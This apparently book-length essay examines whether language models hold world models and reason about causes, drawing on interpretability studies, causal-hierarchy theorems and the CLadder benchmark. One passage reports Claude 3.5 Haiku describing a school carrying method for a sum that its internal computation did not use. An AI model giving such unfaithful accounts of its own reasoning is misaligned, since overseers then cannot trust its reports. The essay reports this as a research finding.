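Suppose the measure is the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one. If it is 4 in the correct run, −2 in the failed run and 2.5 after patching, the effect is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. Copying the activations restores three-quarters of the difference between the two runs.

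*Agentic Large Language Models* calls causal claims based on patching "definitive", which is a little strong, because an edit may push the network into a state that no ordinary text would produce. An edit can also show that a set of activations matters without showing what they represent, as *Xeno-Interpretability* stresses. The evidence is more convincing when random edits of the same size have no such effect, and when researchers know exactly how the output should change, as they can with board games.

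### The Othello network

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on about 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of the squares played, without a picture of the board or the rules. After training, only about 1 in 10,000 of the network's top predictions for the next move was illegal.

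To find out whether the network had memorised the games, the researchers trained another copy without the games that began with one particular move, out of four possible openings. This removed nearly a quarter of all possible games. On games it hadn't seen, this copy still chose an illegal move only about twice in 10,000 times.

They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the activations. The better kind of probe was wrong for fewer than 2 per cent of squares. Next, they adjusted the activations until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, and let the network continue. Its predictions shifted to the moves that would be legal on the edited board. Across 1,000 edits, the average number of errors, measured against the edited board, fell from about 2.7 to about 0.1. The method worked equally well for arrangements of discs that could never occur in a legal game, so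 the network could not have been recalling a game with that position.

Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the network stored the board more simply than Li's team had thought. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), they report that it recorded each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Once the researchers looked for "mine", "yours" and "empty", they could control the network's moves by adding to its activations. Simple probes for black and white had done poorly, so a probe may fail because it tests for the researchers' categories rather than the ones the network uses.

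Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy. The models had also learned similar features, so the original result is unlikely to be an accident of one design. The 99 per cent figure applies only to reading the layout, not to editing it.

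The Othello network computes something that corresponds to the board and uses it to choose moves, so it does more than replay games. But it trained only on one small game with exact rules, and ordinary text describes a far larger and less tidy world.

### A map with impossible streets

Good predictions can also come from a muddled representation. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on taxi journeys in Manhattan, each recorded as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. The networks learned to give directions that were almost always valid.

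The researchers then tested whether the directions fitted a single map. Two routes that lead to the same junction and have the same destination should allow the same continuations, while routes that lead to different junctions should differ in at least one. The networks often failed these checks. The map the researchers drew from the networks' directions contained streets that did not exist, some with impossible orientations and some passing over other streets.

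The mistakes had little effect until something blocked the usual route. According to Vafa, closing 1 per cent of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent. A taxi driver who knew how the streets connected could usually find another way. Failing to do so would be a serious weakness in an AI agent, because people often want agents to deal with unexpected obstacles.

Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello networks. One trained on random games did well on their measures, but one trained on tournament games did not. Tournament players avoid bad moves, so their games show much less of what the rules allow than random games do. Whether a network learns a coherent model of its world or a patchwork of useful heuristics seems to depend partly on how varied its training data are. These results may not apply to large commercial models, which learn from a much wider range of text.

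### Planned rhymes and intermediate steps

In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced which internal features (roughly, the concepts active in the network) contributed to particular answers, then edited some of those features.

In one test, the model was asked for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before the second line began, which suggests that the model chose the rhyme in advance, even though it predicts one token at a time. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green", even though this doesn't rhyme.

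The model had therefore chosen how the line would end and then written the line to lead there. This counts against the view that next-token prediction cannot involve looking ahead. It is a very modest plan by Bratman's standards, since it covers only a few words and nothing comes up in the meantime that would give the model reason to reconsider it.

In another test, the researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin. The researchers found features for Texas that contributed to the answer, and when they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So it was using the state as an intermediate step. They also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin active at the same time. A single answer can thus come partly from something like recall and partly from combining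 facts, and there may be no general answer to which of the two a model does.

The most revealing case for agency was a simple sum, 36 + 59. One path in the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, which gives the right answer but isn't the method the researchers found in the network. By Davidson's standard, the model gave a reason that would justify its answer but did not cause it. Its explanation is therefore not enough to tell us what its reasons are, if it has any. The mismatch alone doesn't show that it has none, because people also give mistaken accounts of why they did things.

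These tracings cover selected examples. The researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model was doing. The edits are good evidence that this model plans and uses intermediate steps in some cases, but not that it typically does so.

### What a model is ready to put into words

If a model can misdescribe how it did a sum, it would help to know which of its internal states it can report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 study by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, addressed this question.

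The paper's title refers to a theory of the brain. You can describe a plan to go shopping, change it, or use it to decide what to do next, but you cannot describe how you adjust your posture as you read. According to the theory, information such as the plan enters a "global workspace", where many processes in the brain can use it. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a language model contains something similar. They argue that a privileged set of representations is available for report and deliberate reasoning, while most of the model's processing remains automatic and inaccessible.

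Their tool is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes, relative to a small change in each input. For example, if raising an activation by 0.01 raises the score of the word "rabbit" by 0.03, the entry for that pair is 3. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the lens averages an activation's effect on later outputs across many contexts to identify the concepts the model is "poised to verbalize". Unlike an ordinary probe, the lens selects representations by their effect on the model's later output.

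An average shows which answers a representation tends to produce. To establish that it produced a particular answer, researchers still have to change the representation in that case and see whether the answer changes.

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory for the brain, comment on the finding in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) and place these representations in a band of intermediate layers. They had discussed the work with one of the Anthropic researchers while it was in progress, and it changed partly in response to their questions. The finding bears on agency as well as consciousness. People can give and revise their reasons only if some of what guides their behaviour is also available for report. A model with such a workspace would meet part of this requirement, though the sum shows that a fluent report may still describe the wrong process.

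### Connections that are not yet causes

Reasoning about causes seems to require a representation of what depends on what. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) tests whether a model can form a related kind of structure from the text it is given. The text follows connections between items in a hidden network shaped like either a grid or a ring. To predict well, the model has to learn which items are neighbours.

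The researchers ran the model on a text based on one network, then copied its activations at the last position into a run on a text based on the other. The model's predictions moved towards the neighbours in the first network, even for connections that never appeared in the second text, although for these the shift became positive only by layer 26. The model might still have picked up those connections from the first text, since the copied activations came from there.

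Another experiment is harder to explain in that way. The researchers calculated a single direction in the activations that separated grids from rings, then added it while the model read ring texts they had not used in the calculation. This recovered about 45 per cent of the difference between the two kinds of prediction. Subtracting the direction had the opposite effect, and adding random directions of the same size did almost nothing. The model had apparently represented the general shape of the network and used it in its predictions.

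Causation has a direction, unlike adjacency between squares on a board. A flat battery silences a talking doll, but silencing the doll does not flatten its battery. A representation of causes would have to record this direction, and researchers could test for such a representation by reversing the direction inside the model. If the representation exists, the model should then give different answers about what would happen if someone changed the battery or the speaker, but the same answers about how often flat batteries and silent dolls occur together. None of the experiments above includes this test. They show that models can compute with representations of boards, states and networks, but not whether a model that correctly explains the doll's silence represents the battery as its cause or only as something people mention when a doll stops talking.

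## What can be learned about causes from records alone

A language model that says a doll is silent because its battery is flat has probably met the two together in many texts. But two things can occur together without either causing the other. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, discuss a finding that countries which eat more chocolate per person also have more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation of 0.79. Eating chocolate is unlikely to cause the prizes. Richer countries probably have more of both, which would make wealth a confounder, a common cause of two things that makes their correlation a misleading guide to the effect of one on the other.

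The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of question about causes: association, intervention and counterfactual. Someone who can answer every question at one level may be unable to answer questions at the next. This matters for language models because in the first stage of training they learn only from records of what people wrote.

### One treatment and three questions

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with the same illness, half of them mild cases and half severe. Its doctors treated 20 per cent of the mild cases and 80 per cent of the severe ones.

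| Patients | Treated | Of these, recovered | Untreated | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| 500 severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| All 1,000 | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |

Questions about association concern what to expect after observing something. The recovery rate was 58 per cent among the treated patients and 70 per cent among the untreated. An insurer who knew only that a patient had received the treatment would be right to expect a worse outcome than for an untreated patient.

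A question about intervention asks what would happen if someone changed something. Would more patients recover if the hospital treated everyone? The figures of 58 and 70 per cent are a poor guide, because the doctors mostly treated people who were likely to do badly anyway. Within each group, the treated patients did better. Pearl writes do(T = t) for setting the treatment from outside, as opposed to observing who received it. If severity is the only common cause of treatment and recovery, the adjustment formula gives the answer:

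P(recovery | do(T = t)) = Σ_s P(recovery | T = t, S = s) × P(S = s)

S stands for severity, and the sum covers mild and severe cases. Treating everyone gives a recovery rate of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70, and treating no one gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55. So the treatment raises the recovery rate by 15 percentage points, although the rate was 12 points lower among treated patients than among untreated ones.

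Severe cases made up 80 per cent of the treated patients, so the observed recovery rate is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 58 per cent. The formula weights the same recovery rates by the shares of mild and severe cases in the whole hospital, which do not depend on whom the doctors chose to treat.

A counterfactual question concerns a particular case. A severely ill patient received the treatment and recovered. Would she have recovered without it? We know that 50 per cent of severe cases recover with treatment and 30 per cent without, but this is not enough to tell. Here are two ways in which 100 severe cases could produce those rates:

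| Type of patient | If the treatment prevents no recoveries | If it prevents as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 30 | 0 |
| Recovers only with treatment | 20 | 50 |
| Recovers only without treatment | 0 | 30 |
| Recovers neither way | 50 | 20 |

In both columns, 50 patients recover with treatment and 30 without. In the left column, 20 of the 50 who recover with treatment needed it, so the chance that our patient needed it is 0.4. In the right column, all 50 needed it, so the chance is 1. The chance is (0.5 − a) / 0.5, where a is the share of severe cases that would recover either way and can be anything from 0 to 0.3.

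Even a perfect trial could not narrow this range, because no patient can be observed both with and without the treatment. If we assume that the treatment never prevents a recovery, the answer is exactly 0.4. A structural causal model would also give an exact answer, because its equations describe how each variable gets its value from its causes and would therefore determine how many patients are of each type. People ask questions like this whenever they decide who deserves credit or blame for an outcome.

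### What the hierarchy theorem rules out

The adjustment formula worked because we knew that severity came first and that the doctors responded to it. Suppose instead that the doctors had chosen whom to treat by tossing a coin, and that "severe" meant severe complications that appeared afterwards. The table could contain the same numbers, but now the treatment would have raised the rate of severe complications from 20 to 80 per cent. Treating everyone would give a recovery rate of 58 per cent, against 70 per cent for treating no one, as in the raw comparison, and the adjusted figures would be wrong. More records, however many, would not help the hospital choose between these explanations, because both predict the same records.

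Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which is summarised in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024). It shows that the answers to all observational questions are almost always insufficient to answer all interventional ones, and that the answers to all interventional questions are almost always insufficient to answer all counterfactual ones. "Almost always" means that a causal model drawn at random from a smooth distribution of possible models has zero probability of being an exception.

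The theorem rules out any method that derives complete causal knowledge from observations without causal assumptions, regardless of the amount of data or the size of the network. Observations can still support particular causal conclusions when combined with an assumption, such as that causes come before their effects. Astronomers, for example, cannot move stars, but they can combine their observations with laws that physicists have tested in laboratories.

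### The causal parrot argument

Language models often answer questions about interventions correctly, even though the theorem may seem to rule this out no matter how much text their developers used. Zečević and colleagues think this is possible because the causal assumptions the theorem requires may already be in the data, which they call a "loop hole" in the theorem.

For example, a researcher can measure altitude and temperature at many places and work out from the measurements that height makes the air colder. But Wikipedia already contains that conclusion in words, and developers train language models on Wikipedia. A model can therefore learn to produce the sentence without having any measurements.

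Zečević and colleagues use what they call a meta structural causal model to explain how a language model can learn correct causal answers from text. An ordinary model of mountain weather has altitude and temperature as its variables, while the variables in a meta-model encode causal facts about other models. One variable might be whether altitude affects temperature, and another might be whether an encyclopedia states that it does. Encyclopedias usually state what is true, so these two variables are correlated. As a result, the question "Why is it cold on mountains?" tends to occur near the right answer. A language model can learn this correlation between question and answer at the level of association, and the answer it then produces will be correct about interventions.

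They conjecture that this is what happened whenever a language model gets causal questions right. Such models would be "causal parrots", which recite causal knowledge that people put into the text. This would also explain why models are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, since a model learns from false statements as well as true ones. They conclude that language models "cannot be causal".

The mechanism is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Zečević and colleagues contrast reading about altitude with learning from physical measurements, which they say is arguably what "understanding" means. But in the terms of the hierarchy theorem, a list of altitudes and temperatures is also only observational. Their suggested method for inferring a causal direction from it assumes that the effect is linear and that the random variation does not follow a normal curve. A written report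 of an experiment can be better evidence about causes than such a list. People also learn most of their causal knowledge from others. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer have never seen any of the data, and we don't call their knowledge parroting for that reason.

The hypothesis is more serious as a claim about new cases. If a model can only recite, it should fail on questions whose answers nobody has written down. Written tests can partly check this.

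The argument also understates what the training data contain. Text contains many reports of interventions, from clinical trials to forum posts by people who replaced a cable and found that the humming stopped. A reader can learn from these reports without carrying out the interventions. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, cite earlier work in which a network inferred causal relations from data that included unlabelled interventions.

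Developers now also train models on the results of the models' own actions, as in the programming tasks with checkable results. When a model changes one line of a program and a test that used to pass then fails, it has evidence from an intervention, so the theorem's limit on observational data does not apply. But this evidence is mostly about software, and for medicine or the weather a model still depends on what people have reported.

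### Learning to experiment by watching

A student could learn a method for running new experiments from a textbook about past ones, even though the book would not contain the new results. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a network can learn such a method purely by imitation.

In each round, a computer generated a new system of five variables, A to E, with random causal links of random strength. An expert program set each variable in turn and observed what changed. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and made the best choice given what it had found. The network learned only to predict the expert's moves from recordings.

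In the recordings, D never affected E, directly or through other variables, although the two could be correlated because of a common cause. In the tests, D was the strongest influence on E, and the network could act for itself. It set the variables one after another, discovered that D affected E, and used this to earn close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched any of four simpler rules. One rule was to repeat whichever earlier action had given the goal variable its highest value, and two others relied on correlations.

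Further tests showed that the network had to intervene because it could not succeed by observing alone. In a version with ten variables, only five mattered in any round, and a cue indicated which five. The network tested the right ones even when that combination had never occurred in training. In a more complex environment with images, verbal explanations helped networks learn the right rule from data in which the possible causes always occurred together. Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights and no training beyond predicting text. They report that it could extend experimental strategies to new cases when its prompt included a few example experiments with explanations and reasoning.

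The network could not have memorised the link from D to E, because that link was not in its training data. This is good evidence that passive training can produce more than memorised causal facts. The result is consistent with the hierarchy theorem, because the recordings showed an expert's interventions and the network then made its own. The conditions were also very favourable, since the expert never planned an experiment badly, whereas ordinary text contains a lot of bad advice about how to find out what causes what.

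### Mistaking one's own guess for evidence

Imitation can go wrong when the expert knew something that the imitator does not. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows where it is always opens the right one. From records of the expert, a model learns that people open each box half the time and always find a prize.

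For prediction, this is all correct. If the expert opens box 1, the prize must be in box 1. Now the model has to choose, and it doesn't know where the prize is. It picks box 1 with probability one half, as the records suggest. If it treats this choice as though the expert had made it, it will conclude that the prize is certainly in box 1. It would have been equally certain about box 2 if it had picked that one. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention:

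P(prize | do(A = 1)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, A = 1) × P(θ) = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5

Here A is the box the model opens and θ is the box that holds the prize. This is the adjustment formula from the hospital example, with the prize's location in place of severity. A doctor's decision to treat someone is evidence that the patient is severely ill, unless the decision was made by tossing a coin.

Ortega and colleagues call the error a self-delusion. Their example is a fast-food chatbot that keeps saying cheeseburgers are on the menu after the customer has corrected it. People who write this have usually read the menu. When a model produces the same sentence as a guess, the sentence becomes part of the text it continues from, and the model continues as if someone who knew had written it. In the same way, the backup agent might guess that the disk is full, write this down, and carry on as if an engineer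 had checked.

The remedy is to treat what comes from outside the system as evidence and the system's own actions as interventions. Ortega and colleagues write that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects". A model that opens box 1 and sees a frog can conclude that the prize is in box 2. They compare this approach with the human nervous system, which sends a copy of each movement command to the senses so that people don't mistake the effects of their own movements for events in the world. Some researchers think this is why people can't tickle themselves. So a system must distinguish what it does from what happens to it just to reason correctly.

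The delusion disappears if the model can see what the expert saw or can infer it from its observations. For example, a backup agent avoids the problem if it reads the error records before naming a cause. Ortega and colleagues also show that training can teach a system to treat data as interventions. Training a model on its own attempts should help as well, because it then learns from the failures its uninformed guesses cause instead of from an expert's successes. Their result is therefore mainly a warning about imitation, and it applies less to models that later get a lot of training on their own attempts.

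### What coping with change implies

The hierarchy theorem concerns what one can conclude about causes from data, while Richens and Everitt start from a system's behaviour. They prove that any system that copes well with a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, whatever its design or training. For example, a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have already had some treatment, and who still makes good decisions without trial and error, must know how that treatment affects their diseases and symptoms.

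The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The decision does not affect the variables that determine whether it succeeds. This is true of a diagnosis or a bet, but not of steering a car.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment, so no single choice is best in all circumstances.
- Someone tells the system what has changed, and it then does nearly as well as possible. It does so after every "local" change to any variable, and after every random mixture of such changes. A local change sets or shifts a variable without making it depend on other variables.

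The proof works by finding the point at which the system changes its decision. Suppose a system bets on whether patients will recover and wins one point for each correct bet. We want to find out what it has learned about p, the probability that a patient recovers if the hospital treats everyone. We tell it that with probability q the hospital will treat everyone, and that otherwise something will prevent all recoveries. The chance of recovery is then q × p, so the system should bet on recovery only when q × p is more than one half.

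We raise q from 0 to 1 and note where the system switches. If it switches at q = 0.714, then p = 0.5 / 0.714 = 0.70, the same figure that the adjustment formula gave for treating everyone. We can calculate this probability from the system's bets without asking the system for it. Repeating the procedure while changing other variables shows which variables affect which. If setting the treatment changes the odds of recovery, but setting recovery does not change who gets the treatment, the arrow runs from treatment to recovery.

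A nearly optimal system may switch a little too early or too late. Near the switching point, the wrong bet scores |2qp − 1| fewer points on average than the right one. If the system never loses more than δ = 0.05 points in this way, the estimate of p from its switching point lies between 0.7 / 1.05 = 0.67 and 0.7 / 0.95 = 0.74. Halving δ roughly halves the error. Richens and Everitt prove that in general, for small δ, the error in the causal model grows in proportion to δ. Weak causal links may go undetected. If the system's decisions are perfect, the procedure recovers the exact causal graph and probabilities for everything that influences success, except in some very finely balanced cases.

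They also prove that, conversely, a causal model is enough to cope with these changes. The models in the theorem contain a causal graph and probabilities, but not the equations needed to answer counterfactual questions about how each patient would have fared otherwise. A system could therefore make perfect decisions in every hospital without being able to tell whether our severely ill patient needed her treatment.

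### Many goals in one environment

Richens and Everitt's first assumption excludes cases where an agent changes the things that determine its success, but AI agents usually do change them. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem about systems that act step by step. In that paper, a world model is a set of probabilities for what each action will lead to in each state of the environment.

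They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the system always sees which state it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. The probabilities never change. The system receives goals made up of as many as n steps in order, including goals that offer a choice, such as "fix the machine or fetch an engineer". For each of these goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action has a certain result, anyone who can give the system goals and watch its choices can estimate P with an error of at most

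√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door with probability 0.75, and δ is 0.1. The error is at most 0.20 if the robot can handle goals with 11 steps, and at most 0.065 if it can handle goals with 101 steps. Even a system that often fails must have an accurate model if it meets this standard for long enough goals.

The proof again uses the point at which the robot switches goals. We let the robot choose between two goals for 20 pushes, which are that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times. Its first action shows which goal it has chosen. While r is small, the door will probably open more than r times, so a perfect robot chooses the second goal. It switches to the first when r reaches 15, the median number of openings, and 15 / 20 gives the probability of 0.75. A less reliable robot might switch at 14 or 16, so its failures make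 the estimate less exact.

Systems that pursue only immediate results are an exception. To open a door on its next move, such a system only needs to know that pushing works more often than pulling, not how often either works. Richens and colleagues prove that the system's choices, even if perfect, need not reveal anything about those probabilities. A bacterium swimming towards food may be such a system.

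*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The system may choose at random, as language models usually do, as long as δ is below one half. If δ were one half, the system could meet the standard by tossing a coin between any two goals, and we could learn nothing from its choices. The system also doesn't need to see the true state of its environment.

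Cifuentes shows that much simpler goals are enough for systems that don't choose at random. One can ask the robot to choose between making the door open r times in a row and having one push fail. If each push has a 0.75 chance of opening the door, the chance of four openings in a row is 0.32, which is better than the 0.25 chance of a failure, but the chance of five is only 0.24. If the robot chooses the openings when r is four and the failure when r is five, the door must open between 72 and 75.5 per cent of the time. Longer runs of failures narrow this range, and the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, which is faster than in the original theorem.

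Cifuentes points out that the result about hidden states holds even if all states look the same to the system. This is because the goals refer to the true states, so the system may reach a goal without being able to tell. There is also no time limit, so it can wander at random until it has made enough attempts. It only has to work out which goal is more likely to succeed. A penalty for slowness might make the theorem false.

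All these theorems show that one can extract a world model from the system's behaviour. Richens and colleagues stress that this does not show whether the system uses the model to plan or what the system can be said to know. Unlike the theorems, the experiments that edited the Othello network's activations gave evidence that the network used its world model.

### Why changed environments demand more

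A system needs less causal knowledge to succeed at every task in one environment than to succeed when the environment changes. Suppose pressing a button usually turns on a light and a buzzer at the same moment. The light may set off the buzzer through a light sensor, or the buzzer may set off the light through a microphone. A system that has learned how often the button produces both can plan perfectly for any goal that involves pressing it, even if it hasn't learned which device sets off the other.

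Then somebody removes the bulb. The buzzer will stay silent if the light was driving it, and otherwise it will still sound. The system can't tell from the old success rates which will happen. Richens and colleagues make this point with two variables that change in the same time step, where the probabilities that matter for planning fit either causal direction. These probabilities still contain some causal information, because they describe the effects of the system's own actions.

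| What the system does well | What one can work out from its choices | What it may not have learned |
|---|---|---|
| Gets immediate results | Possibly nothing about the probabilities | How often an action works |
| Reaches many long goals in one environment | The effects of its own actions | Which of two simultaneous events causes the other |
| Makes good decisions after every local change | The causal graph and probabilities for whatever affects its success | What would have happened in a particular case |

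Accurate directions with every street open were therefore weak evidence that the taxi networks had learned Manhattan's street map, and closing a few streets revealed gaps in what they had learned.

### Whether any current system meets the conditions

No current AI agent has been shown to meet the conditions of these theorems, and it is hard to see how one could outside a small artificial world. The office's computers have too many possible states to list, the backup agent sees few of them, and people change files while it works. Richens and Everitt's theorem requires good decisions after every local change to every relevant variable, and nobody could test every such change. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent might be very good at some goals and fail completely at others of the same length, in which case their theorem guarantees nothing.

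In practice, the conclusion may hold even when its assumptions are not fully met. Richens and colleagues trained agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the models the researchers extracted from the agents' choices were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because an environment with 20 states is tiny.

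People don't meet the conditions either, since nobody makes good decisions after every possible change, but we don't conclude that people have no causal knowledge. A system that makes good decisions after a broad enough range of changes must have a causal model, but a system that falls short may still have part of one. Richens and Everitt expect a system that copes with fewer kinds of change to have learned correspondingly less about causes.

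This partly answers the causal parrot argument, which concerns where a model's causal statements came from, because the theorems apply regardless of the source. If the backup agent could cope with any change to the backup system, it would need information about how the system's parts affect one another, even if all of that information came from manuals. Some of it might be in the agent's stored notes rather than in the language model.

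To apply this reasoning to a real agent, researchers would have to change one part of its environment at a time and see whether its decisions change as they should. Success on routine jobs would not be enough, because an agent that has repaired a hundred backups that all failed from a full disk may have learned only that the error messages usually stop after it deletes some files.

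## How language models do on written questions about interventions and counterfactuals

Researchers can test whether language models only recite what people have written about causes by asking them questions that nobody has answered before. The researchers describe a small imaginary world, state what affects what, supply some probabilities and ask what would happen if someone changed something. On the best-known test of this kind, recent models get over 90 per cent of the questions right. A simple program that has no information about causes gets 87 per cent, so a high score may not show that a model can reason about causes.

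### How CLadder builds a question

In 2023, Jin, Chen and colleagues, in *CLADDER*, presented a set of more than 10,000 yes-or-no questions covering all three of Pearl's levels. A program writes each question as follows:

1. It picks a causal graph with three or four variables, for example one in which a confounder affects both a treatment and its outcome.
2. It picks a type of question, such as whether the treatment raises the chance of the outcome.
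3. It works out which probabilities a reader would need, and supplies values for them.
4. It calculates the correct answer.
5. It picks a story that gives the variables names, and turns everything into English sentences.

The questions describe the graph only in sentences such as "vaccination has a direct effect on the fatality rate". Some stories fit common sense. Others have absurd effects, such as a change in the shape of someone's ears, or use invented words like "zory" and "qixy". A model can't have memorised whether zory causes qixy, so these stories should show whether it is answering from memory.

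One question describes a disease. Being physically vulnerable affects both whether people get vaccinated and whether they die, and vaccination also affects whether they die. Half of the population is vulnerable. The question gives these death rates:

| Group | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable people | 4% | 7% |
| Strong people | 1% | 5.8% |
| Everyone | 5% | 4.5% |

Does getting vaccinated increase the likelihood of death? Someone who looked only at the bottom row would say yes. But vulnerability is a confounder here, like severity in the hospital example, and the adjustment formula gives

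0.5 × (0.04 − 0.07) + 0.5 × (0.01 − 0.058) = −0.039

Vaccination lowers the death rate by 3.9 percentage points, so the correct answer is no.

The bottom row is impossible, so a careful reader could fairly complain that the question contradicts itself. Vaccinated people are a mixture of vulnerable and strong people, so their death rate must be between 1 and 4 per cent. For the same reason, the rate for unvaccinated people must be at least 5.8 per cent. The error doesn't change the answer, and it may not be typical, since Jin and colleagues chose this question as an illustration.

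In 2023, GPT-4 answered about 62 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It reached 70.4 per cent when the researchers told it to write down the graph, the type of question and the formula before answering. Newer models have scored much higher. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, used the same program to produce 9,866 new questions. GPT-5.5 got 94.7 per cent of them right and GPT-5.6 Sol 93.5 per cent, when each could reason at moderate length before answering.

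### A program that scores 87 per cent without causal reasoning

Clarke and colleagues doubt that these scores show causal reasoning. They took some of the questions and trained a random forest on them, a standard program that combines the predictions of many small decision trees. It received only surface features of each question, such as its length, the first, second and last probabilities in it, and whether it contained phrases like "less likely". It had no description of the causal graph, but got 87 per cent of the other questions right.

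The program that writes the questions leaves patterns in them that a model could use to find the answers. Many questions about the effect of a treatment begin with the probability of the outcome without the treatment and then with it, and comparing these two numbers nearly always gives the right answer. In some sets of questions, the effects in a given story are nearly always in the same direction, so recognising the story is often enough to answer correctly.

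But comparing the two numbers is sometimes the right method, as it was in the version of the hospital example where the doctors tossed a coin. A program can therefore get the right answer by a rule that a good reasoner would also use, without being able to identify when the rule applies.

The forest learned from answered examples, and Clarke and colleagues suspect that the commercial models did too. CLadder's questions have been public since 2023, and people have copied them into many collections. To test how much exposure could raise scores, the researchers trained four openly available models on CLadder questions. The models scored between 52 and 64 per cent before training, above 80 per cent after 2,000 examples, and above 94 per cent after 16,000. A model with 3 billion weights improved about as fast as one with 32 billion, which suggests that the task they were learning did not require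 much sophistication.

This shows that a model could reach such scores through exposure, but not that GPT-5.5 did. Scores on two types of question help to separate the explanations. The first type, the deterministic counterfactual, gives rules without probabilities and asks what would have happened. The second reports a correlation between two independent causes of one effect and asks whether one cause affects the other. Among silent dolls, for example, those with working speakers are more likely to have flat batteries, but a flat battery does not repair a speaker. The right answer is always no, or yes if the question asks whether one cause does *not* affect the other.

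| Percentage correct | All questions | Deterministic counterfactuals | Two independent causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8 | 48.6 | 100 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 71.0 | 67.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5.2, quick answer | 76.3 | 62.2 | 50.7 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 91.7 | 88.9 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.5, quick answer | 81.4 | 70.1 | 56.9 |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 94.7 | 94.0 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, quick answer | 84.4 | 72.2 | 73.1 |
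| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 93.5 | 93.4 | 69.7 |

The forest does no better than chance on the deterministic counterfactuals, so its features can't explain why the reasoning models get about nine in ten of them right. The questions about independent causes have the simplest pattern in the test, so a model that had learned CLadder's patterns should have learned this one first. Yet even with reasoning, GPT-5.2 got only 58.6 per cent of these questions right. So exposure to those patterns doesn't seem to fully explain the results, though a model might have learned some patterns and missed others.

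Reasoning before the answer also raised the overall scores of all three newer models by 9 to 15 points. This gain is easier to explain if the written steps help the models reach the answer than if the models were recognising familiar wording. But the same table also has evidence that the models have not mastered causal reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol got nearly a third of the questions about two independent causes wrong, even though it follows from the graph in one step that neither cause affects the other.

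### Deleting what the answer depends on

Clarke and colleagues also removed parts of the questions. Each question begins with a statement that the imaginary world contains no unmentioned causes, followed by a description of the graph. Without this information, the answer does not strictly follow. Deleting either part or both lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The researchers then deleted the first probability, the second, or all of them, which made the answer impossible to calculate. The models did worse, but remained 11 to 21 points above chance. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models are unlikely to be reasoning formally about causes, because a formal reasoner would have dropped to 50 per cent.

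That conclusion is too strong. A student who has mastered the adjustment formula will still guess if half of a multiple-choice question is missing, and she will often guess correctly from what is left. Her guess tells us very little about how she answers complete questions.

A question can still contain a lot of information after its graph is deleted. Without the graph, the vaccination question still lists death rates for vulnerable and strong people, and most readers would guess that vulnerable people are both more likely to seek a vaccine and more likely to die. They could then do the same calculation as before, but they would be relying on an assumption that the question no longer states, and they couldn't point this out in a yes-or-no answer.

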